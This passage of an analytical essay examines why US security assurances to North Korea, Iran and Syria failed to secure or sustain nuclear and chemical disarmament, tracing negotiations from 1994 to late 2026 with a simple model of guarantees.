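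Kim Jong Il, who had just succeeded his father, also received a personal letter. In *US President Bill Clinton's Letter of Assurances* (1994), the president promised to use "the full powers of my office" to arrange the reactors and the fuel. If this failed through no fault of North Korea's, he would provide both from the United States, "subject to the approval of the U.S. Congress". The letter did not mention Kim's safety or his government's. Less than three weeks later, Clinton's party lost control of Congress to Republicans who disliked the deal.

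The communique of October 2000 came closest to addressing a ruler's fears. Kim had sent Marshal Jo Myong Rok, one of his closest associates, to the White House, a visit recounted in Chinoy's *No Hostile Intent* (2010). The *US – DPRK Joint Communique* (U.S. Department of State, 2000) based relations on respect for sovereignty and non-interference in internal affairs, which on its face rules out subversion as well as invasion. It also raised the prospect of a visit by President Clinton, but he had three months left in office and never went. In January 2002 his successor, George W. Bush, named North Korea as part of an "axis of evil".

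Bush's negotiators produced the text with the largest North Korean commitment, the Joint Statement. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published it in *Six-Party Talks, Beijing, China* (2005), on behalf of the two Koreas, China, Japan, Russia and the United States. The American pledge described an intention, which a government can change without breaking its word. The United States and North Korea would normalise relations "subject to their respective bilateral policies", which left Washington free to raise missiles or human rights first. They would discuss a power reactor "at an appropriate time".

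Within a day of the agreement, North Korea announced that it would not disarm until it had the reactor. Four days before the signing, the US Treasury had accused a bank in Macau of laundering North Korean money, and the authorities there froze about $25 million. The Treasury's case concerned counterfeiting and other crimes, so the agreement did not forbid it. Pauly warns about this kind of entanglement. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

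### How the "Libya model" became a threat

On 22 March 2011, while Libya was being bombed, a North Korean foreign ministry spokesman said that Washington had used "such sweet words as 'guarantee of security'" to coax Libya into disarming and had then attacked it. *Koreans say Libya proves need for strong defense* (Griswold, 2011), an article in a socialist newspaper that agreed with him, quotes the statement at length. In February 2013, days after North Korea's third nuclear test, the state news agency wrote of the "tragic consequences" for countries that had abandoned nuclear programmes halfway, according to TRANSCEND Media Service's *North Korea Cites 'Tragedy' of Countries That Give Up Nuclear Programs*.

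The comparison with Libya was already a sore point when John Bolton became President Trump's national security adviser in April 2018. Trump had agreed to meet Kim Jong Un, Kim Jong Il's son. On 29 April a television interviewer asked Bolton whether North Korea would have to give up its weapons, fuel and missiles before the United States conceded anything. "We have very much in mind the Libya model from 2003, 2004," he replied, as AFP reported in *Libya denuclearization model for N.Korea* (2018). He meant the speed and completeness of Libya's disarmament, and he acknowledged that Libya's programme had been much smaller.

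Trump took "Libyan model" to mean the 2011 war in Libya. On 17 May he said that under his deal Kim "would be running his country" and the country would become very rich. He added that nobody had ever told Qaddafi, "we're going to give you protection" (Diamond, 2018, *President Trump dismisses "Libyan model" on North Korea*). He then said of Libya's fate, "That model would take place if we don't make a deal."

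Trump's statement is about as close as an American president has come to publicly offering Kim a guarantee of regime survival, and it came with a threat to destroy his government. Trump's distinction between Libya and North Korea has some basis, since Qaddafi had asked for a security guarantee and failed to get one. But it was odd to present Libya as an example of what happens when a leader refuses a deal, because Qaddafi had accepted one. Choquette (2018) observes in *The Wrong Model* that Bolton used the phrase "Libya model" to mean a disarmament agreement, Trump used it to mean a threat of invasion, and the North Koreans used it to mean a reason to keep the bomb.

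Vice President Mike Pence repeated the threat on 21 May. Choe Son Hui, a vice foreign minister, called him a "political dummy" for comparing a nuclear-armed state with a country that had "simply installed a few items of equipment and fiddled around with them". In her statement, published by North Korea Leadership Watch as *Choe Son Hui Issues Statement on Forthcoming US-DPRK Summit* (2018), she said that North Korea had "paid a heavy price" to avoid following in Libya's footsteps. On 24 May Trump cancelled the summit, citing the statement's "tremendous anger and open hostility", according to *North Korea Rejects the Libya Model* (2018). North Korea had blown up tunnels at its nuclear test site that day in front of foreign journalists. The two sides then reconciled and met on 12 June.

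North Korean officials' statements about Qaddafi are easy to overinterpret. The country had tested two nuclear devices before he fell, so his death cannot be why it wanted them, and it still discussed disarmament in 2018, knowing what had happened to him. Official statements can also serve to justify a policy already chosen. Still, the argument has persuaded people with no reason to favor North Korea. Choquette quotes Dan Coats, Trump's director of national intelligence, who took the lesson of Libya to be that states with nuclear weapons should never give them up and states without them should get them.

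### From Singapore to Hanoi

At Singapore, Trump "committed to provide security guarantees" (White House, 2018). The phrase appears in an introductory paragraph of the statement. The four numbered commitments that follow cover new relations, a peace regime, denuclearization and the remains of missing soldiers, but don't specify what the guarantees would contain or when they would begin. Kim's commitment was almost as vague, because "denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula" can include the American forces that protect South Korea, and North Korea had long read it that way.

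Earlier North Korean demands had been mostly military. In July 2016 the government listed five conditions for denuclearization, all about American nuclear weapons or the troops authorised to use them, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Shifts on Denuclearization*. In his 2019 New Year speech, Kim again called for an end to joint American and South Korean exercises, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute. But when he met Trump in Hanoi eight weeks later, he asked for sanctions relief.

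VietNamNet reported that the foreign minister, Ri Yong Ho, set out the offer at a midnight press conference on 28 February. North Korea would permanently dismantle all the plants at Yongbyon that made plutonium and enriched uranium, with American experts present, and would stop nuclear and long-range missile tests. In exchange, it wanted relief from five of the eleven sets of UN sanctions, the ones adopted in 2016 and 2017 that hurt the civilian economy. Washington had insisted on "one more step" beyond Yongbyon.

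Ri also explained why North Korea had shifted its focus from security to sanctions relief. In remarks quoted in ISDP's *North Korea's Signaling on Nuclear Weapons and Negotiations*, he said that security was the most important issue, but that his government had judged that Washington would find military steps "more burdensome" than sanctions relief.

That may be true, but North Korea also had stronger reasons than courtesy to seek sanctions relief rather than a promise of safety. It could check sanctions relief by counting the coal it was allowed to export, but it could never be sure that an attack wasn't coming. UN sanctions are also hard to restore once the Security Council has lifted them, because Russia or China could veto a new resolution, so the United States could not have taken back this concession by itself. Most importantly, the offer let North Korea keep all the weapons it had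 already made. Those weapons would go on protecting it, so it did not need a promise of safety in exchange for Yongbyon.

The Americans thought the exchange was lopsided. Biersteker and Lanz note that Ri's "partial" relief covered every UN sanction adopted since 2016, by far the most extensive in force. Trump told reporters that Kim wanted to disarm only in "areas that are less important than the areas that we want", according to the transcript in HRNK's *The Presidents News Conference in Hanoi Vietnam* (2021). Reuters later reported that Trump had handed Kim a paper asking him to transfer his nuclear weapons and bomb fuel to the United States, roughly what Bolton had meant by the Libya model. KINU, a South Korean government research institute, judged that Pyongyang saw the full American demands as too great a risk "without a proper security guarantee". The United States had still not specified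 what its Singapore promise, made eight months earlier, would involve.

The North's position then hardened. In August 2019 the state news agency carried an article saying that the North would "never barter the strategic security of the country" for sanctions relief (The Diplomat, 2019). In June 2020 Ri Yong Ho's successor, Ri Son Gwon, said that when Americans spoke of "security guarantees" they meant preemptive nuclear strikes, according to the Asia Business Daily's *North Korea*.

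### Whether any promise could have been enough

Many people conclude from this history that North Korea was always going to build the bomb. While the 1994 freeze was in force, North Korea bought centrifuges from A. Q. Khan, who was also supplying Libya, and so opened a second route to a weapon. This breached the Agreed Framework, which required it to carry out an earlier declaration with South Korea that banned uranium enrichment. In 2005 it promised to give up all its weapons, and thirteen months later it tested one. But North Korea also had little reason to trust an American promise to last. Fifteen months after the United States assured it of "no hostile intent", the American president named it as part of an "axis of evil".

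The guarantor's condition, G ≤ C + R, suggests a more hopeful answer, at least for the 1990s. Even without nuclear weapons, North Korea would be costly to attack. Choquette points to its army of more than a million and its ability to devastate Seoul with artillery. In the earlier example, disarming cut the cost of removing a ruler from 100 to 10, so the promise failed when a crisis raised the gain to 40. If artillery had kept that cost at 50, the promise would have survived the same crisis even with no penalty for breaking it. The Kims ruled for more than half a century after the Korean War before they tested a nuclear weapon.

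The argument is weaker now that North Korea has the bomb. Its ruler would be trading protection that works for artillery and promises, and he would have to consider how well the artillery would survive a modern air campaign. A promise that might have kept North Korea from building nuclear weapons would not necessarily persuade it to give them up.

### The case that a deal was within reach

Defenders of diplomacy point first to the plutonium freeze, which inspectors monitored for eight years. The freeze was a large success, though most people remember the deal as a failure. North Korea never finished its two larger reactors, which by American estimates could have produced enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year.

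On the same view, the United States delivered late and grudgingly. Fuel oil often arrived behind schedule. Builders poured the first concrete for the power reactors in August 2002, less than a year before the target date for finishing one. Washington eased its main trade sanctions only in June 2000, according to the Arms Control Association's summary of the framework. In 2002 a leaked Pentagon review listed North Korea among the countries the United States might need to strike with nuclear weapons, which is hard to reconcile with the promised assurances against such a strike. After American officials confronted North Korea about enrichment that October, the consortium stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

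The 2005 statement followed a similar course. After North Korea got its frozen money back, it shut Yongbyon again and, in June 2008, demolished the cooling tower there. The United States took the country off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. The talks then broke down over how inspectors would check what North Korea had declared.

This evidence shows that North Korea was willing to accept limits on what it made, and that both governments then broke or neglected their commitments. It doesn't show that the North would have handed over finished weapons, because every agreement deferred that step and none lasted long enough to reach it. Still, a freeze from 2002 would have left North Korea with material for perhaps a handful of bombs, considerably fewer than it has now.

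### The danger at home

Another argument holds that all these assurances addressed the wrong danger. An American promise not to invade does not protect the ruler from a palace coup, a split in the army or a population that has learned how people live in South Korea. The Kims have taken such dangers seriously. Kim Jong Un had his uncle Jang Song Thaek executed in 2013, and in 2017 assassins used a nerve agent to kill his half-brother Kim Jong Nam at Kuala Lumpur airport, a murder that American and South Korean officials blamed on North Korea. A 2020 law allows the death penalty for distributing South Korean films and broadcasts. Permanent American hostility helps justify the poverty, the controls and the size of the army, while a successful nuclear programme gives the ruler an achievement to show for them.

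If this is right, some American offers made disarmament less attractive. Trump promised that North Korea would become very rich, but Kim might have seen wealth that came through foreign investors, tourists and mobile phones as the start of his regime's collapse. Litwak made a similar argument about rulers and economic integration generally.

The earlier formula for the value of office shows roughly how much this matters. Suppose Kim's removal risk is 2 percent a year, with half a percentage point of that coming from abroad. A perfect American guarantee would remove that half point and raise the value of office from 1,449 to about 1,556. But if the opening that came with the deal added one point of risk at home, the value would fall to about 1,356, leaving him worse off than with no guarantee. A 7 percent increase in private benefits would make up the loss, so the argument explains a flat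 refusal only if opening up is considerably more dangerous than that. If it added five points of risk, he would need about 62 percent more.

The strongest evidence against this view is that Kim asked for sanctions relief at Hanoi, which a ruler who feared prosperity would hardly do. But Kim may well want trade he can control and fear other kinds. If relief let North Korea sell coal and textiles, state companies would earn money they could pass on to generals and party officials, and few foreigners would enter the country.

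The two kinds of danger are also connected. A nuclear weapon cannot stop a mutiny, but it can stop foreigners from helping one, and Qaddafi was destroyed by a revolt with foreign help. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The "Libya Model" and What's Next in North Korea* cites an anonymous South Korean, quoted in the *New York Times* in 2011, who expected the leadership of a collapsing North Korea to threaten to use its weapons to stay in power. To be worth as much as those weapons, an outside guarantee would have to commit the United States to stand aside while Kim put down a revolt. No American text from 1994 to 2018 came close to saying that.

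### Warheads, a law and a treaty with Russia

North Korea has since arranged its protection without Washington. SIPRI estimates its 2026 arsenal at about 60 warheads. A law of September 2022 allows the country to use them if, among other cases, an attack on its leadership is under way or judged imminent. If an attack endangers the nuclear command system, the law calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately". Kim has in effect written himself a personal guarantee, because a government that killed him first would still risk a nuclear strike. His officers might not launch after his death, but few governments would want to take that chance. When the law passed, Kim said there would be no more bargaining over the weapons.

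The treaty that Kim and Vladimir Putin signed in June 2024 is much stronger on paper than anything the Americans offered. If either country suffers an armed invasion and is in a state of war, the other must provide military and other assistance without delay and with all means at its disposal. This is a full security guarantee, though the clause refers to each side's own laws, which leaves room for interpretation. The treaty does not cover a coup or an uprising. Russia also broke its commitments to Ukraine, but Kim has some leverage over Putin that Kyiv lacked, since he has sent thousands of soldiers and large amounts of ammunition for the war there.

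These arrangements have changed what Kim needs from the United States. *Kim's Second Byungjin* (Seiler, 2026) describes a policy of expanding the nuclear programme while improving relations with countries willing to tolerate it. *Byungjin*, Korean for "parallel advance", was Kim's name in 2013 for building up the economy and the arsenal together. In August 2026 North Korea's foreign ministry called the weapons an absolute guarantee for defending the country's sovereignty (The Korea Times, *N. Korea denounces US hostile policy toward it, vows 'toughest' response*, 2026).

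### The talks in 2026

Kim's one standing condition for new talks is that the United States give up denuclearization as its goal. Lee (2026), in *What Draws Trump to Kim Jong Un?*, thinks Kim can wait, because Russia and China support him and his arsenal keeps growing. Trump has moved some way toward Kim's position. Asked on 19 August whether denuclearization was still the aim, he said, "I don't want to talk about that," and said North Korea had 57 "very powerful nuclear weapons". He had also scaled back that month's exercise with South Korea. Meanwhile, his State Department reaffirmed that it wanted complete denuclearization, so Kim could reasonably have wondered which position was US policy.

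Moon Chung-in, a former adviser to the South Korean president, argues for arms control instead. In Bahk (2026), *Denuclearization can no longer be on agenda for US-NK talks*, he says the North will reject any talks on disarmament. He proposes that it first suspend its nuclear and missile activities, then reduce its arsenal, and give up the arsenal only in the long run. Pyongyang would want diplomatic relations, sanctions relief and foreign investment in return. One attraction of this sequence is that it postpones Washington's guarantee of Kim's survival, which has always been the hardest promise to believe. Kim would not need that guarantee in the early stages because he would still have the weapons that protect him. Either side could also stop if the other did.

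The main objection comes from people who would live near the remaining weapons. Lee expects a deal that freezes the missiles able to reach American cities but leaves South Korean cities exposed. Experts cited in *Trump floats Kim summit in China* (Park, 2026) also warn of a deal that eases sanctions while the North keeps its short-range missiles. This is a serious objection to a narrow freeze, and Lee wants Washington to keep pressing for denuclearization as well. The objection is weaker against a freeze on all nuclear production, because the current alternative is an arsenal that grows without limit. Other rulers would still see that North Korea's ruler had been rewarded for building weapons in breach of his promises.

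In August, Moon thought the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November would be the ideal time for Trump and Kim to meet, provided that envoys and a task force prepared for the meeting. By 12 November he saw no sign of such preparation and cited the distrust left over from Hanoi, according to *Chances of Trump-Kim meeting at APEC grow slim* (Yi, 2026). Edward Howell, an Oxford specialist on North Korea, thought that Trump's defeat in the midterm elections had made a meeting slightly more likely. He told Cole (2026), in *Trump touts Kim Jong-un meeting as he departs for Asia*, that with Trump weakened, Pyongyang might respond to an American call for talks, provided that it offered no nuclear concessions in them.

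Trump himself raised expectations of a meeting with Kim. On 16 November he said he might see Kim in China and that President Xi Jinping might invite him (The Korea Times, *Trump says he may meet with Kim Jong-un while in China*, 2026). The next day he said Kim "would like to" attend the APEC summit (The Korea Herald, *Trump says Kim 'would like to' attend APEC summit in China*, 2026). On 18 November, the day before Trump was due to see Xi and Putin, Kim was still keeping everyone waiting, as Cabello (2026) put it in *¿Dónde está Kim Jong-un?*. As of that day, he and Trump had not met since June 2019.

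## Iran: a nuclear deal without a promise about the regime

Unlike Kim, Iran's rulers had no warheads to protect them when they negotiated limits on their nuclear programme with the United States and five other powers. In July 2015, less than four years after Qaddafi's death, they accepted an agreement that did not mention their survival. The United States left the deal in 2018 and bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. In February 2026 it joined Israel in a war that began with the killing of Iran's supreme leader.

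### The agreement of 2015

The deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action or JCPOA, limited how much uranium Iran could enrich and to what level. Power reactors typically run on uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent, while bombs need about 90 percent. Iran agreed that for 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium, down from about 10,000. It also cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100. American officials calculated that Iran would then need a year to produce enough material for one bomb, instead of two or three months. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checked Iran's compliance.

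In return, the other parties lifted the sanctions they had imposed over the nuclear programme. The US Treasury estimated that Iran could then spend about $50 billion of its more than $100 billion in assets frozen abroad. If any of the other parties alleged a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote, so the United States, Britain or France could restore the sanctions alone. Iran had no comparable way to punish the others and could only warn that it would stop complying if they reimposed sanctions.

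### Why a promise about the regime was not needed

President Obama told the UN General Assembly in 2013 that the United States was not seeking regime change in Iran, but this was a statement of his policy, and the JCPOA did not make it a commitment. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* attributes Iran's consent to three other developments, each of which made it more believable that sanctions would end if Iran complied.

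The Obama administration separated the nuclear dispute from its quarrels with Iran over missiles and foreign policy, and tied separate penalties to each. Iran could therefore get the nuclear sanctions lifted without giving up its missiles or abandoning Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia it arms. Critics saw this as the deal's main defect, but it also did much to make the deal safe for Iran's rulers, because they relied on missiles and allied militias to deter an attack.

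Congress could have wrecked the deal by refusing to lift sanctions, so a law passed in May 2015 set out how and when it could object. Congress had 60 days to review the agreement, and opponents would have needed two thirds of both houses to override Obama's veto. They did not get a resolution through the Senate. Israel, the other likely spoiler, had considered bombing Iran's nuclear sites on its own and decided against it.

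Iran also kept the means to restart its nuclear program. It stored most of its surplus centrifuges and kept its scientists, so it would lose time and money if betrayed but would not be permanently disarmed. Qaddafi, by contrast, had shipped his centrifuges to the United States.

None of this bound anyone for long. Israel had made no promise, and the law restrained Congress but did not make the agreement a treaty. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators had written an open letter warning Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke such a deal immediately. If each new presidential term brought a 25 percent chance of withdrawal, the deal would have had less than a one-in-three chance of surviving the four elections that fell within its 15 years of limits on enrichment.

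### The American withdrawal and the demand for a guarantee

Donald Trump had campaigned against the JCPOA, and in May 2018 he withdrew from it and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. His administration argued that more pressure would produce a better deal. The JCPOA did have real weaknesses, since its main limits would expire and it did not cover Iran's missiles. But the penalty for breaking the promise, R in the guarantor's condition, was low for Trump and may have been negative, because many of his voters would have blamed him for staying in.

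The day before the withdrawal, Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, offered to stay in the agreement if the other signatories guaranteed its benefits, as Majidyar (2018) reported. The European governments wanted to provide that guarantee, but they could not make their companies trade with Iran when the United States threatened to shut those companies out of the American market. A year after the withdrawal, Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits, and in 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 percent.

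President Biden wanted to restore the deal, and talks opened in Vienna in April 2021. Iran, which had accepted the 2015 deal without a guarantee against US withdrawal, now demanded one. Abbas Araghchi, then its chief negotiator, said that June that it was "impossible for us to return to the agreement" without such a guarantee, according to Lokmat Times' *Iran demands guarantees from US on stability of n-deal*. Iran kept this demand after its government changed. In November the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council complained that Biden lacked the authority to give assurances about future administrations (Al-Monitor's *Iran wants guarantee that US won't quit nuclear deal again* (2021)).

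He had a point about the authority. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, had just said that any future Republican president would "tear up" the deal. Iran's foreign ministry replied that Biden needed to show that his signature meant something, and asked for "objective guarantees" (Tasnim's *‘Objective Guarantees’ Needed on JCPOA Given US Regimes’ Rogue Nature* (2021)). Biden's envoy, Robert Malley, answered that "there is no such thing as a guarantee", as quoted in The National Interest's *Is the Iran Nuclear Deal Dead Without a U.S. Guarantee?*. He added that the president did not intend to spend months negotiating a return only to withdraw.

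Washington's explanation was that, under the US constitution, an agreement a president makes on his own authority does not bind the next one. Ahmad Zeidabadi, an Iranian journalist and former political prisoner, told his own government that the guarantee Tehran wanted would mean turning the JCPOA into a treaty, Iran International reported. That would have taken 67 votes in a Senate where nearly half the members opposed the deal. Even a treaty might not have held, because presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate. George W. Bush withdrew from one on missile defence in 2002, and Trump from one on medium-range missiles in 2019.

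The constitution only partly explains the refusal. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *Iran Wants Legal Pledge US Won't Leave Nuclear Deal Again*, Biden would not promise to stay in the deal even for his own term. He had the power to make that promise. Presumably he wanted to keep the option of threatening sanctions over disputes the deal did not cover, which is a small example of the assurance dilemma.

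The guarantee was still in dispute in May 2022, when an adviser to Iran's negotiators called it the most fundamental of the remaining problems, and the talks faded later that year. Trump's return to office in January 2025 showed that Iran had identified the danger correctly, but it is less clear that holding out was wise. A deal restored in 2022 would probably have given Iran more than two years of oil sales and access to its frozen money before Trump could end it, and Iran could have kept its centrifuges in storage as before. Because it refused an unreliable promise, Iran got no sanctions relief and kept all the uranium that its enemies later cited as a reason to attack.

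### The strikes of June 2025

Trump reopened talks with Iran in the spring of 2025, with Oman as the intermediary. The United States demanded that Iran give up its whole nuclear programme, and Iran refused, citing its rights under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. New Lines Institute's *How to Handle Iran’s Nuclear Ambitions* judges that this impasse had not yet doomed the talks. On 13 June, two days before the next round, Israel attacked Iranian nuclear and military sites, beginning twelve days of fighting. According to National Security Journal's chronology, Trump demanded Iran's unconditional surrender on 17 June, and American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear facilities on the 21st.

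By then an attack on Iran was much less risky than it had been in 2015. Israel had crippled Hezbollah in the autumn of 2024 and damaged Iran's air defences that October. The missiles and militias that the JCPOA had not restricted no longer deterred an attack as they once had, and the United States had abandoned its commitments under the deal in 2018.

The Trump administration described its strikes as a limited attack on Iran's nuclear programme. Defense Priorities, an American research group that favours military restraint, argued afterwards that Trump's threats were already severe enough but that Iran's rulers doubted his assurances. He had approved an Israeli attack during negotiations, then joined it, and had begun to talk about regime change. In September, Britain, France and Germany also restored UN sanctions through the mechanism in the 2015 nuclear deal.

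### The war of 2026 and the succession

Talks resumed early in 2026 while Trump sent two aircraft carriers, dozens of warships and an estimated 15,000 additional troops to the region. Drezner's *How To Flunk Coercive Diplomacy 101* quotes Ali Vaez, who directs Iran research at the International Crisis Group, as saying that Iran's leaders saw giving in as more dangerous than being bombed again. They expected that a concession would bring no relief and would encourage Washington to finish them off. Ali Khamenei, supreme leader since 1989, had long maintained that the United States objected to the Islamic Republic's existence rather than to its nuclear programme.

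On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and an Israeli air strike killed Khamenei in Tehran on the first day. Trump and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, indicated that they wanted regime change and called on Iranians to take over the government once the strikes had broken it. Pauly, interviewed a week later in Brown University's *A nuclear security scholar’s take on recent military actions in Iran* (2026), said it looked like "a regime change operation from the air". He expected it to fail. He thought someone would take over with the army's support and might be more repressive and more interested in nuclear weapons.

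The first part of that forecast came true within days, when Khamenei's son Mojtaba became supreme leader on 8 March. The attack killed the ruler but left the regime in place, so a promise to spare one would not have protected the other. The attack also made the new ruler harder to reassure, since any American promise would come from a government that had helped kill his father.

American aims became less clear as the war went on. Small Wars Journal lists unclear and shifting demands among the reasons military success did not produce a political result. It adds that the attacks weakened the command structures Iran needed to negotiate and enforce an agreement. In November Trump said regime change had never been a goal, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump seeks ‘permanent’ deal to block Iran’s nuclear ambitions* (2026). He also said the United States had dealt with two groups of Iranian leaders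 and was now dealing with a third.

This contradicts what he said in February. It also offers Mojtaba Khamenei little reassurance, even if he believes it, because a president who doesn't call the removal of two sets of leaders regime change could remove a third and not call that regime change either.

### The Islamabad memorandum

Pakistan brokered a ceasefire on 8 April, and on 17 June Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed the Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding. Geo News' *Text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding released by US* (2026) prints the full text as an American official read it to reporters. The two governments undertake not to start any war or military operation against each other and "to refrain from interfering in each other's internal affairs". In the terms used for the earlier cases, this is a security assurance, which the JCPOA lacked, and the promise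 not to interfere brings it close to a regime-survival guarantee.

| American pledge | What it could protect | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| No war, military operation, threat or use of force | The state, and its leaders against air strikes | Covers the "allies in the current war", but Israel says it is not bound |
| No interference in internal affairs | The regime, against foreign help to its opponents | Does not define interference |
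| American forces leave Iran's vicinity within 30 days of a final deal | Makes a surprise attack harder | The forces can come back |
| A binding Security Council resolution to endorse the final deal | Adds legal force | The United States can veto any attempt to enforce it |

Two of these pledges have discouraging precedents. In the 1981 agreement that freed its hostages in Tehran, the United States promised not to intervene politically or militarily in Iran's internal affairs. The Security Council endorsed the JCPOA in 2015, but that did not stop Trump from leaving it. The last point of the memorandum covers the Council's role in a new deal, according to Xinhua's *U.S. officials release full text of U.S.-Iran MoU* (2026).

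Washington also offered to help arrange at least $300 billion for reconstruction and to end all sanctions on an agreed schedule. Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons. It agreed, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium on its own soil under IAEA supervision. The two sides left the question of enrichment to a final deal, due within 60 days. Mojtaba Khamenei gave his permission but said he held a "different view" of what the text should include (Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026)).

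Trump said the agreement achieved "everything we set out to accomplish", while Israel declared that it was not bound (Sim, 2026, *The US and Iran publish their official agreement. Here's what's in it*). Israel had at least held back from attacking in 2015, but now it was a party to the war and wanted to keep its freedom to strike Hezbollah in Lebanon, where the memorandum also declared the fighting over. American and Iranian negotiators agreed to set up a cell to monitor the ceasefire there without knowing whether Israel would take part.

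The ceasefire broke down within two weeks. The United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships in the Strait of Hormuz, a shipping route for much of the world's oil, and struck back. Negotiators still met in Doha at the end of June, but they missed the 17 August deadline for a final deal.

### The talks of autumn 2026

Five days later *Without a binding ‘no aggression, no threat’ US guarantee* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, argued that any deal without an enforceable American commitment not to attack or threaten Iran or its allies would be only "a lull before another storm". In September Iran sent Washington, through Qatar, seven conditions for talks, including an end to the war on all fronts and the release of frozen money (The New Indian Express' *Iran sets seven conditions for talks with US through Qatar* (2026)).

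Trump also wanted a guarantee, saying at the end of October that Iran would have to guarantee it would never have nuclear weapons, according to Radio Farda. After his party lost the midterm elections, he said he was about to decide whether to end or resume the war, while Tehran reviewed proposals from Qatar and showed more flexibility on its nuclear programme (International Business Times' *Chances of U.S.-Iran Deal Reportedly Climb With Tehran Showing More Flexibility* (2026)).

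By 20 November the two positions were fairly clear. Araghchi, now foreign minister, wanted "an agreement that would ensure there was no further war" and proof that Washington was serious. He said Iran had discussed confidence-building measures with the mediators and insisted on keeping its enriched uranium in the country, though he thought a fair solution was possible. Trump replied that Iran wanted a deal, but not one acceptable to him (Reuters' *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable* (2026)). A day later, Trump was reported to be seeking a "permanent" bar on an Iranian weapon.

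Each government is asking for something permanent from an opponent it expects to cheat. Inspectors can measure uranium, so Iran's promise is easier to check than the American one. But Iran can't easily make a permanent promise either, because a later government could expel the inspectors, and nobody can remove what its scientists know. Keeping the uranium at home protects Iran somewhat if the United States breaks its promise, but for the same reason it makes Iran's own promise less convincing.

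On 5 December, at a conference in Doha, Araghchi called the June memorandum an "available basis" for negotiation and said that Iran wanted conditions that would prevent further attacks (Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026)). The two sides had not reached a final agreement or announced who would enforce a promise not to attack. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had suggested allowing Iran limited civilian enrichment in exchange for free passage through the strait (Geo News' *Tehran lays down conditions for US diplomacy* (2026)). That exchange would settle the disputes over enrichment and passage, but not the question of who would enforce a promise not to attack.

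Iran was meanwhile relying on the strait for protection. The naval commander of its Revolutionary Guards said that traffic had fallen from more than 3,600 ships a month to five or six a day, and Araghchi made reopening conditional on Washington carrying out its side of the memorandum. Unlike dismantling a weapon, reopening the strait is a step Iran can reverse if the other side breaks its word. But the United States has responded by blockading Iran's own ports, and the threat of closure did not prevent the attack in February.

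### Stopping short of a weapon, or approaching one

Many people will conclude from Iran, as from Libya, that restraint makes a regime vulnerable. Iran spent two decades developing the ability to build a bomb without building one. The United States broke the one agreement that rewarded this restraint, and Iran's enemies attacked it twice in nine months. North Korea built a bomb, and Trump spent that November hoping to meet its ruler. Pauly warned in March that Iran's next leaders might decide that their predecessors had erred by not going "for the bomb soon enough".

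The other reading is that Iran brought on the attacks by refusing to stay away from a nuclear weapon. It had run a secret weapons programme before 2003. By June 2025 it held more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further, and had no convincing civilian use for it. The day before Israel struck, the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. During the years when Iran kept to the 2015 deal's limits, neither Israel nor the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Both could also reasonably fear that if they waited for proof that Iran had decided to build a bomb, they would be too late to stop it.

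The two readings are easier to reconcile than they look. Suppose an enemy would gain 5 and lose 10 by attacking a ruler with no nuclear programme, so it leaves him alone. If he comes close to a bomb, the enemy might gain 40 and lose only 20, so it attacks. Once he has a working bomb, the enemy might lose 100, and he is safe again. Iran spent years close to a bomb without having one. It could have left that position by returning to the 2015 limits or by building a weapon, but Israeli intelligence had penetrated the country so deeply that trying to build one quickly would probably have brought the attack sooner.

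The war of 2026 fits this pattern less well than the strikes of 2025. Those strikes had already set the programme back, and Defense Priorities argued before the war that an Iranian weapon was not imminent. But the government had come to look weak. Its security forces had killed large numbers of protesters in January, and its enemies had reason to think it might fall. If that weakness was the deciding factor in going to war, a stricter nuclear agreement might not have saved Khamenei unless it had also given Washington and Israel a reason to leave him in power.

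## Syria, Venezuela and exile: protecting the person of the ruler

The air strike that killed Ali Khamenei left the Islamic Republic in place. In Syria, by contrast, Bashar al-Assad's government collapsed in December 2024, but he escaped to Moscow. Eleven years earlier he had handed over about 1,300 tons of chemical weapons to avoid an American attack, in a deal that promised nothing about his government or himself.

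### The chemical weapons deal of 2013

On 21 August 2013 rockets filled with sarin, a nerve agent, hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus, and killed an estimated 1,400 people. President Obama, who had called the use of chemical weapons a red line, prepared air strikes and asked Congress to approve them. Russia then proposed that Syria put its chemical weapons under international control, and Assad accepted. On Russian television he set two conditions: the United States had to stop threatening him and stop arming the rebels. Al Arabiya's *Assad* (2013) quotes him as saying that he decided because of Russia, not American threats. American officials thought the threat of strikes had persuaded him, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Is Syria backtracking on chemical weapons pledge?* (2013) judged them highly unlikely to accept either condition.

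Assad got neither condition in writing. The United States and Russia settled the terms on 14 September. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which polices the treaty banning those weapons, reproduced the text in *Framework for Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013). Syria had to list its weapons within a week and let inspectors into any site, and its whole programme was to be eliminated by mid-2014. The text contains no pledge to leave Syria alone and does not mention Assad. If he cheated, the Security Council "should impose measures under Chapter VII", the part of the UN Charter that allows sanctions and force. Those measures would need a further vote, which Russia could veto, and the veto probably protected Assad better than a promise from Washington would have.

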